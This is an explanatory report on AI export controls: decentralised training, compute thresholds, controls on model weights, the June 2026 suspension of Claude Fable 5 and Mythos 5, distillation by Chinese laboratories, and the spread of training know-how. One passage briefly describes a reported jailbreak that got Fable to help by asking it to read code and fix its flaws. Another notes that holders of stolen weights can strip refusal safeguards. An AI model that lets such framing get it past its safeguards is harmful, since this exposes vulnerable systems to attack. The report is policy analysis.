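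| Training compute (FLOP) | Sites | Hardware cost | Ordinary compute for the same quality (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The quality falls behind because a small site can't hold a large model. The developer has to train a smaller one on far more data than is efficient, or split the model between sites and lose accuracy in the data sent between them. For $3.8 billion, the developer would get a model about as good as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Rahman's figures for thousands of sites are very uncertain because they are based on experiments with at most 16 copies.

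The two-year limit also matters because a slow run is pointless if someone who starts later, with better chips and methods, finishes a better model first. Rahman allows two years because the treaty would slow progress everywhere, but puts the limit at about four and a half months at today's pace of progress. The largest run in the table uses about 75,000 H100s, and finishing it in four and a half months would take more than 400,000.

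A regulator could look for the sites through their electricity use. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes, so a site hidden in a house would stand out on the meter. A factory or large office could mask that load, and Parshall counts about 235,000 American premises that use enough power to do so. The more sites a training run uses, the more likely random inspections are to find at least one.

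Parshall estimates that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 130 sites, far fewer than Rahman's 4,706, partly because Parshall's sites have connections ten times as fast. Inspectors would then need fewer than 3,000 visits a year to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one of the sites within two years. With Rahman's 4,706 sites, about 75 visits a year would be enough. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP uses 13 sites and would take about 24,000 visits a year.

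Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing electricity at an estimated 4,000 sites, each drawing roughly as much power as 16 H100s. The local utility cut the theft by more than 80 per cent.

But these searches need a government that trusts its own meters and can send inspectors, which the United States can't do in China. A Chinese state programme would also have no reason to limit itself to 16 chips per site. It could put thousands in each of a few buildings and lose much less computing power than Rahman's developer. Its main limit would be the number of chips it could get.

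### Volunteers and home computers

Volunteer projects are growing quickly from a low base. Epoch AI found that the computing power used in the largest decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. If that continued, and the computing power used in frontier training kept growing fivefold a year, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Covenant-72B fell short of that pace, using less than twice the compute of the earlier Consilience run.

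Epoch AI thinks internet connections won't limit these projects for some time, but doubts that they will gather a frontier laboratory's computing power this decade. It compares them with Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins and once had about 280,000 graphics chips. At its peak speed, Folding@home could have done 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, but it would have needed six and a half years to match the computation used to train Grok 4. Kryś and colleagues warn that AI training is a very different kind of work, so even that estimate is generous.

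A frontier model is also too big to fit in the memory of an ordinary home computer's graphics card. The start-up Pluralis gets around this by giving each machine only part of the model, but it has done so with models of about 8 billion parameters. In *Part III*, a report on security mechanisms built into AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue that small amounts of unregistered computing would probably not stop governments from controlling the most powerful models.

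Bitcoin is the best evidence that a scattered network could gather enough computing to train a frontier model, if it paid people as well as Bitcoin does. Bitcoin miners have built about $30 billion worth of infrastructure, and Epoch AI estimates that the same sum would buy enough AI computing for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Most of the machines in such a network would probably be in commercial data centres rather than homes, and people would still have to buy the chips.

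A network with no owner would also be hard to stop. Kryś and colleagues point out that it could replace a machine that dropped out and keep running, and that there would be no obvious person to hold responsible.

### Lower limits for clusters

A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly 50,000 H100s. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents is thousands of times lower. Rahman found that 50 of Nvidia's older A100s stay under the treaty's limit on computing power, even though they have 4,000 gigabytes of fast memory, three times as much as 16 H100s, and can hold a much larger model.

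Rahman therefore proposes that owners also register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of such memory. This would cut the largest model that fits on one unregistered site from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. A developer would need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about 50 per cent more. These increases would hardly deter a state, though the extra sites would need more staff, who might reveal the project. Parshall suggests that a state might even move memory from other devices onto its chips by hand.

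Rahman expects ordinary research machines to fall below the limit, but a fixed limit will cover more harmless users with each generation of chips. By Parshall's figures, a standard server with eight B200s already equals about 18 H100s, so every participant in Covenant-72B would have had to register. Kryś and colleagues also see benefits in decentralised training that a strict limit could put at risk, such as letting people train on private data without handing it over and making AI less dependent on a few companies.

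If a memory limit wasn't enough, Barnett suggests, governments could lower the cluster threshold further, which would require more intrusive checks, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Rahman doubts that traffic monitoring would work, because a site can take part in a run of more than 10²⁵ FLOP with under 40 megabits per second of encrypted data, less than the average American household's upload speed, and can vary the timing to disguise the traffic.

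Kryś and colleagues call splitting a training run between cloud providers "compute structuring". The providers, like the operators behind the laboratory's 66 contracts, would struggle to notice it unless they shared information about their customers.

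## Can model weights be kept from spreading?

A laboratory that obtains another developer's finished weights doesn't need to train its own model. Barnett points out that a model may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train but only a small cluster to run. Sixteen H100s have enough fast memory to hold a one-terabyte model, about the size of the top open ones. Serving millions of customers takes far more chips than a government would need to run a model for its own hackers or weapons designers.

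Copying a terabyte of model weights takes about 13 minutes over a line of 10 gigabits per second, and about 37 hours at a home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. The copy works exactly as well as the original. The owner still has the original, so they may never notice the theft, and nobody can recall the copies.

### One entry on the control list

The United States has put model weights on the Commerce Control List only once, when the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created ECCN 4E091. The entry covered closed models, whose weights are unpublished, if their training had taken at least 10²⁶ operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security considered training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. By the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, a trillion-parameter model that uses all its parameters reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.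 A laboratory with 50,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would reach it in about two months.

BIS did not control weaker models because copies were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones. It expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities, such as developing weapons of mass destruction, significantly easier. If the weights of such a model were diverted even once, a terrorist group could gain permanent use of all its capabilities, and further copies would be hard to stop. Anyone who has the weights can also more easily remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests.

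Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 partner countries and territories, such as Japan and Taiwan, could receive controlled weights without a licence in most of the world if they met security conditions. BIS applied a presumption of denial to most other recipients. The entry also covered weights trained abroad on chips that fell under American rules.

The Bureau of Industry and Security excluded open-weight models from its controls because it judged that, for the time being, the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks. With open weights, small research groups could study the models' safety, and small companies could build products such as translation tools. The bureau knew of no open-weight model that had taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train. It also excluded closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, since there would be little reason to steal a model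 when a better one was free.

An American company would have needed a licence to send a controlled model to a Swiss bank, and BIS would probably have refused to grant one. Because of these exclusions, the same company could have posted the weights online without a licence, for anyone to download, including the Chinese army.

BIS never enforced the entry, and the November 2026 rule formally removed it, according to Morrison Foerster.

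### Eighteen days in June

The Diffusion Rule put no new restrictions on using a model through an app or a programming interface, where the weights stay on the developer's machines. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted that kind of access.

Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos 5, a more powerful model that few customers could use. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, whereas ECCN 4E091 had exempted foreign staff of American companies. A blog post by the consultancy Digital Applied, *Fable 5 & Mythos Hit US Export Controls* (2026), describes the order as an "is informed" letter, which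 BIS uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence.

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order didn't require a general shutdown. Anthropic still took both models offline for everyone to make sure it complied. An email address and a payment card don't show a customer's citizenship, and a foreign national may be using the models from inside the United States. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed ways to check users' nationality.

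The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, which consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work. If so, foreign users who lost Fable because of the order could get the same help from a competitor's model.

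ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press report, called the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models. The order came ten days after President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for vetting such models.

The government eased the restrictions in stages. A small group of American cybersecurity firms got Mythos 5 back first, according to the German broadcaster DW. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the models no longer needed a licence for export, "including deemed export or deemed reexport" (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them. Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are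 back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

A government can therefore cut off a hosted model within hours if the developer obeys and nobody else has the weights. No chip control works that fast, and no control can cut off a model that people have already downloaded. Keeping out one group while serving everyone else is much harder. Anthropic described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Checks that were 99.99 per cent accurate would still produce 20,000 errors across 200 million users.

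The order is weaker evidence about China than its scope suggests, because Anthropic already refused to sell access there. The order mainly affected customers who had been using the models openly.

### Stolen weights

Because thieves don't apply for export licences, controls on weights can reduce theft only indirectly, by limiting how many places hold a copy and making those places more secure. This indirect effect may have been the most useful part of ECCN 4E091. BIS accepted that American companies might need to keep their models in data centres abroad to serve foreign customers well, and it attached security conditions to the licence exception that allowed this.

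A single leak is enough for model weights to spread, so every extra data centre that holds a copy adds to the risk. A developer can lower that risk by serving foreign customers from fewer sites, though those customers may get slower responses.

The developer can also limit how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights, because a model's answers are mostly text, which takes up little space. If a site normally sends out 50 gigabytes of text a day, a thief who hides the weights in a tenth of that traffic needs 200 days to take a terabyte. By then the developer may have released a better model. The limit doesn't help if an employee can plug in a drive and copy the weights onto it.

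In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first Llama model only with approved researchers, but somebody posted them online within about a week.

There is little public evidence on whether anyone has stolen the weights of a leading closed model, and a successful thief would have good reason to keep quiet. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions a former Google engineer whom the Justice Department indicted in 2024 for allegedly sharing AI trade secrets with two Chinese companies. Trade secrets can help a rival build a model, but the rival still has to train it.

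### Weights that anyone can download

Open-weight models spread capability without theft, because the developer puts the files online and people in any country can copy them. American law had already faced this problem with encryption code, and BIS followed the same principle for weights, so its rules don't control published weights.

People can also improve a published model and keep the result private. ECCN 4E091 still didn't apply if the extra training used no more than a quarter of the operations needed to match the best open model, or a fixed allowance, whichever was higher. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave the allowance as 2 × 10²⁵ operations in its explanation of the rule and 2.5 × 10²⁵ in the entry itself. Either figure is more than 40 times the compute used for Covenant-72B, the model that volunteers trained over the internet.

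Each stronger open model would also have shortened the list of controlled ones. Suppose open models trail closed ones by six months. A closed model released in January would need a licence until about July, when an equally good open model came out and the exclusion took effect. The control could then delay foreign users by six months at most, and by less if the gap were smaller.

The United States could try to lengthen the delay by stopping American companies from publishing their best models. But Chinese developers release many of the strongest open-weight models, and an American licence requirement wouldn't stop them. A ban might keep a particular American model from spreading for a while, but it would do little to limit access to the same capabilities once a Chinese developer had published a model that matched it.

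### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation lets a developer copy some of a closed model's skills without ever getting its weights. It trains one model, the "student", on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Developers routinely use it on their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. When the teacher belongs to somebody else, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The developer chooses the skills it wants, such as fixing software bugs, and prepares thousands or millions of tasks that need them.
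2. It sends the tasks to the teacher through an ordinary paid account and saves the answers, with any reasoning the teacher writes out.
3. It throws away bad answers. For code this can be automatic, because a program either passes its tests or doesn't.
4. It trains the student to produce the answers that are left.
5. It tests the student, finds the weak spots and goes back to the teacher with new tasks.

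In the fourth step, training reduces the following quantity, known as the loss:

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the task, yₜ is the next token of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student assigns to that token, given the task and the answer so far. If the student assigns the right token a probability of 0.1, that token adds 2.3 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9, it adds only 0.1. After enough examples, the student tends to answer similar tasks as the teacher would.

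AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes, for example, how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and used another OpenAI model to translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

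The student model still needs its own pre-training, because a few thousand answers can't teach it language or general knowledge. Reuters notes that distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model does or remove the need for advanced computing power. Researchers have also studied combining several existing models to outperform any one of them.

Distillation isn't illegal in itself. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors, but only through their terms of service, and a breach-of-contract claim in California poses little risk to a company in Shenzhen.

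### Sixteen million exchanges

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) is the most detailed public account of distillation from a closed American model. In it, Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
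|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Coding, using software tools, operating a computer |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and using software tools |

Besides collecting answers, DeepSeek allegedly had Claude grade work against a rubric so that the grades could serve as rewards in training its own model. It also asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer.

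Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The laboratories allegedly went through resellers, which run large networks of accounts on Anthropic's service and on other companies' cloud platforms. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic closed an account, the reseller opened another.

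The 24,000 accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer might get through in a few weeks. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by comparing accounts and finding near-identical prompts, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. It traced some accounts to particular researchers. An AI company can make these comparisons because it sees every request, whereas a chip maker can't easily compare its customers' customers because it never sees what they do with the chips.

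But a provider that sees a request may still not stop it in time. Once an answer is in the student model's training data, it is as hard to recall as a copied weight file. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. Distillers can also start using the best available model the day it comes out. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

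Making accounts harder to open would raise the cost. At 700 exchanges per account, a million exchanges take about 1,400 accounts. If a fake identity costs $1, that adds only about $1,400, but if better checks raise the price to $100, it adds about $140,000. Anthropic says it has tightened checks on the types of account that resellers abused most, such as education and security research accounts, and now shares warning signs with other companies. Honest students and small companies have to go through the same checks.

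### How much does distillation explain?

American officials have made bigger claims than Anthropic's. On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published a joint advisory with the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It accused the three companies that Anthropic had named, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of distilling US models. The companies had obtained billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) adds that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. The agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop.

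OpenAI had separately told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. The Chinese embassy in Washington denied earlier American accusations and said that Beijing took intellectual property seriously, TechRadar reports. A US official told Reuters that Chinese regulators had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in Chengdu in July. According to the official, the regulators said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft, but made no firm commitment.

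The same official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters, as AsiaOne reports, that it was only one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The published numbers don't settle the argument. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens, less than 2 per cent of the roughly 2 trillion on which Meta trained Llama 2 in 2023. DeepSeek's share would be 300 million tokens, which makes the claim about "the core" of its strategy hard to believe on this evidence alone. But long coding sessions may contain many more tokens, and Anthropic presumably didn't find every campaign. A small amount of well-chosen data can also matter a great deal late in training, which is why researchers in Shanghai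 considered 5,000 answers worth using.

A fair test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, and compare the results. The laboratories could do this, but they have little reason to publish the results. Without such a test, the evidence supports the claim that distillation helped Chinese developers, and probably that it helped some of them a lot, but not that it was the main reason for their progress.

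Anthropic, by contrast, argues that rapid Chinese progress does not prove that chip controls fail, because that progress depends partly on American models and large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and supports the controls, so it has an interest in this reading. Its first reason is sound, but distillation still weakens the controls by providing a way around them.

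The second half depends on the kind of training. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 32 billion tokens of a teacher's answers takes 6 × 70 billion × 32 billion, or about 1.3 × 10²² operations. A thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would finish in under ten hours. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, the answers would cost about $480,000, about as much as ten smuggled H100s. Reinforcement learning on tasks that the teacher helped to write needs much more computing power, as does pre-training the student. Chip controls therefore limit how good a student a laboratory can build, but hardly affect its ability to collect the answers and train a model on them.

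Distilled models may also struggle to surpass the models they learn from. The researchers in Shanghai warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. Kratsios, the White House science director, argued in April 2026 that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up as detection improved, according to Axios. These limits hardly matter to many buyers. A system for one military task, for example, doesn't have to beat the best American model at everything. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), another Reuters investigation, found researchers at Chinese military institutions using OpenAI's and Anthropic's outputs to train defence systems.

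### Are closed weights still worth controlling?

Because open models are close behind and distillation is cheap, the case for a licence requirement for closed weights rests on the newest models. If a new model can find serious flaws in other countries' software, keeping its weights with the developer for a few months gives defenders time to fix those flaws. Another model trained on its answers will gain some of its skills, but someone who steals the weights gets all of them, without the safeguards, and can run the model where nobody is monitoring it.

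Such a control should also place a fairly small burden on developers. Few companies train models of this size, and they already guard the weights because those are what they sell. Most of their foreign customers need only the model's outputs, not its weights. A licence requirement would mainly affect where a developer stores its copies and how well it protects them.

Critics can point out that a company with so much to lose already has a strong reason to secure its model weights without a licensing requirement, but the company bears only part of the harm from a theft. If a stolen model helps somebody attack a power grid, the developer loses a few months' advantage but doesn't bear the harm to everyone left without electricity. Governments also know more than companies about foreign intelligence services. Security rules backed by inspections would address these problems more directly than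 an export licence, and they would also cover copies inside the United States, which thieves can reach too.

The fixed threshold is a more serious weakness. Training methods improve so quickly that a new closed model trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations could soon match the ones BIS was worried about. BIS said it would consider better measures of capability as they appeared, but it abandoned the entry before choosing one.

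The Bureau of Industry and Security did anticipate distillation. Under a technical note to ECCN 4E091, if more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data to the model's total. If the other model's weights were closed, the operations used to train it counted too. A small model distilled from a frontier model could therefore need its own licence. But 32 billion tokens would be well under a tenth of most large training runs, and a laboratory that published its distilled model was exempt anyway.

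The government could still act after the entry was removed, because the June order didn't depend on it. A letter to one company can quickly stop a transfer or a service, which suits an emergency. But it gives other developers no threshold to plan around, and it can't reach a distiller who is already using somebody else's name.

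## Can training know-how be controlled?

A laboratory that has chips still needs to know how to train a model on them. It can read other developers' papers or steal their trade secrets, such as code, settings and internal documents. It can also hire their engineers, who have a lot of tacit knowledge.

Training know-how is found in published papers, private company records and experienced engineers, and different laws apply to each. For example, a model may suddenly get worse halfway through its training. A paper may describe a method that makes this less likely, and the company's records may show which settings fixed the problem last time. An engineer who has rescued several such runs can often tell from the charts whether to go back a day and skip some data or look for a faulty chip.

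### What American law reaches

The deemed-export rule covers what a foreign employee learns inside the United States, but only if exporting the technology to the employee's home country would need a licence. The Commerce Control List covers technology for making advanced chips, but it has no entry for methods of training large language models. Even the abandoned entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091, didn't cover training methods. A Chinese engineer on a work visa can therefore usually learn how her American employer trains its models without anyone applying for a licence.

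End-use controls cover a little more. BIS warned in May 2025 that Americans who help a Chinese company train a model may need a licence if they know that the model is for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, but few engineers at a commercial laboratory would know that.

The regulations exclude published information, so a company can remove its own training method from their scope by posting it online or presenting it at an open conference. A separate exclusion covers fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share.

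Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It doesn't cover an engineer's general skill. California, where many leading AI companies are based, also refuses to enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, so an engineer there can move to a rival the next day if she takes none of her employer's documents.

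### Two thousand pages from Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another, Zhisuan. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

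The files described Google's own AI chips, its systems built from graphics chips, a network card that moves data between machines, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. This is knowledge about running a training cluster, not a finished model or a recipe for one. A start-up without a chip factory would have had little use for the chip designs, but the software for coordinating chips could have saved it a good deal of trial and error.

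Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025 they expanded the case to seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Ding's lawyer told the jury that "he never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). The jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026.

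In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese government or knew he would. Prosecutors had cited Ding's application to a state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. The judge upheld the trade-secret convictions but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

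Each trade-secret count carries up to ten years in prison. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives his fine as $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives it as $25,000. Ding is appealing his conviction, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts.

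On 19 October the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the start-up programme MiraclePlus, which had given Zhisuan seed money, and on three companies linked to MiraclePlus. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's AI achievements had "nothing to do with" stolen trade secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

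Prosecutors never charged Ding with breaking export controls. They prosecuted him under trade-secret law, but only after he had been copying files for about a year. If his lawyer was right that he never passed the files on, the prosecution may still have kept Google's methods from a Chinese competitor. His sentence is unlikely to deter a better-organised thief with government backing.

### How people and methods move

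An engineer who changes jobs and takes only what she remembers breaks no law, and companies on both sides of the Pacific compete for such engineers. ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui, a longtime Google researcher, in early 2025 to lead AI research. Tencent made Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, its chief AI scientist in December 2025.

China also trains many researchers of its own. The American think tank MacroPolo used researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, as a sample of the field's best. Between 2019 and 2022, the share with a first degree from China rose from 29 to 47 per cent, and the share working in China rose from 11 to 28 per cent. Researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of the people credited on DeepSeek's main papers had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution. Tighter rules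 on foreign staff in the United States would therefore not have affected most of DeepSeek's team.

Developers can adopt published training methods without hiring the people who invented them. In late 2024 the American researcher Keller Jordan and several collaborators released Muon, a new way of updating a model's parameters during training. Moonshot AI reported a larger test in February 2025 and used a modified version to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model it released that July.

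Keeping a method secret doesn't always delay competitors for long. OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, in September 2024 and didn't publish how it had trained it. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the short gap is less surprising if training methods improve severalfold each year, especially if DeepSeek also used distillation. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a report on its method, and within days a group at Berkeley had produced similar reasoning behaviour in a small model on a number puzzle.

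Other evidence suggests that developers still keep valuable methods to themselves. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates improvements shared across the field from those particular to one developer. Shared improvements made training 7.5 times more efficient over the period it covers, while differences between developers changed the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of up to 61. The study concludes that know-how may spread more slowly than people often assume. However, it leaves out reasoning models such as o1. Results also varied a lot between models from the same developer, so secret methods may not explain the whole gap.

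Developers can differ that much in efficiency and still produce models of similar quality, because a developer with worse methods can use more chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models tested on different benchmarks on a single scale. The ten best models were within about 0.2 points of each other, while the best score was rising by 0.55 points a year, so the tenth-best was about four months behind. A laboratory that can't buy more chips can't make up for weaker methods this way, so secrecy at American companies should hurt Chinese developers more when chip controls are working.

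### The same capability from fewer chips

Algorithmic progress means getting the same capability from less training compute. The term is slightly misleading because better training data is responsible for part of the improvement, and Epoch AI thinks it may be the larger part. If the computing power needed falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it is:

C(t) = C₀ ÷ rᵗ

C₀ is the amount needed today. Barnett's range of 3 to 60 for r gives very different results after only two years. The table shows how many chips it would then take to train the equal of a model that takes 50,000 H100s today, if the run took the same time.

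| Yearly reduction | Computing power still needed | H100s | Chips just under the 4,800 TPP limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1/9 | 5,600 | 18,300 |
| 10 times | 1/100 | 500 | 1,650 |
| 60 times | 1/3,600 | 14 | 46 |

The last column ignores the power lost in linking weaker chips and the extra limit on performance relative to chip size. A buyer who stays under the limit would still need a large cluster at the low end of the range, but only a few dozen chips at the high end, where the limit would not protect today's best capability. The November 2026 rule on renting, which starts at about 758 H100s, would stop covering such a run after nearly four years at the low rate and just over one year at the high rate.

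The low figure comes from a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The study found that the computing power needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). That is a factor of 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed a factor of about 4, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes.

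The high figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which looks at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it finds the models that reached that level with less computing power than any before them, and fits a line to them to measure how fast the required computing power fell. The weighted average of these rates is about 60 times a year, but the median is only 16. The author forecast a rate of 20 for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

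Such trend lines often rest on a handful of models. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that gain were repeated every month for a year, the total improvement would be 5¹², or about 244 million times. The older method has a different weakness, because it assumes that all laboratories have equally good techniques at any given time. Epoch AI's best guess is that the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. Over two years, that interval implies a fall by a factor of between 4 and 2,500.

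The relevant rate for export controls is the one for developers who are catching up, which is probably higher than the rate for the first developer to reach a capability. A follower can train on a stronger model's answers, which reduces the computing it needs, but only after someone else has trained the stronger model. The high estimates are therefore more relevant to a government that wants to deny China a particular capability than to one that wants to preserve a lead.

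Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues give a reason to expect less progress for anyone with few chips in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing power to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Most of the other changes they tested gave small savings that were about the same share at any scale. Two changes that help more at larger scales, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data, made up 88 per cent of the gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale.

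If that pattern holds, a laboratory limited to a small cluster gains less from a published method than a laboratory with a large one. But the largest model tested had only 29 million parameters, and the results were extrapolated to training runs about 100,000 times bigger than any tested. The experiments also did not cover better data or the training that follows pre-training, both of which might help small developers more.

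Algorithmic progress also makes it harder to set a threshold. In the 1990s officials kept raising the limit for computers because ordinary machines kept getting faster. Ordinary AI chips are getting faster too, which raises the lowest practical threshold, but better methods lower the amount of computing power needed for dangerous training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly concludes that inspectors enforcing a treaty would have to monitor more and more of the world's chips to catch training at a given level of capability. Eventually no threshold could cover dangerous training without also covering many ordinary users.

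### Should governments restrict the research?

A government could try to slow algorithmic progress itself. Barnett thinks some limits on research would probably be necessary if governments wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. He proposes an international agreement that would bind both the United States and China, but some of his reasoning also applies to export controls. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a government could track them and interview them regularly about their work. A rival state would also struggle to recruit many of them into a secret programme unnoticed.

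Companies already withhold a lot about how they train their models. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, its training data and the computing power used. The differences between developers in the "Secret Sauce" study suggest that such secrecy has some effect. A government could strengthen it without censoring anyone by helping companies protect their networks and vet their staff.

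Requiring a licence to publish would be much harder to defend. American courts treat source code as speech, though the encryption cases of the 1990s ended without settling how far export controls may restrict it. Blocking publication has been difficult even for nuclear secrets. In 1979 the government used a law written for such secrets to win a temporary order against The Progressive, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. No comparable law covers AI research.

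The restrictions would also mainly hurt the side that imposed them. Chinese developers could keep publishing the detailed reports that American researchers read and use. Academics who couldn't publish in the United States might leave, possibly for China. Skill that is hard to write down mostly leaves with the people who have it, so a government worried about losing know-how may do more good by making it easy for foreign researchers to stay than by restricting what they can read.

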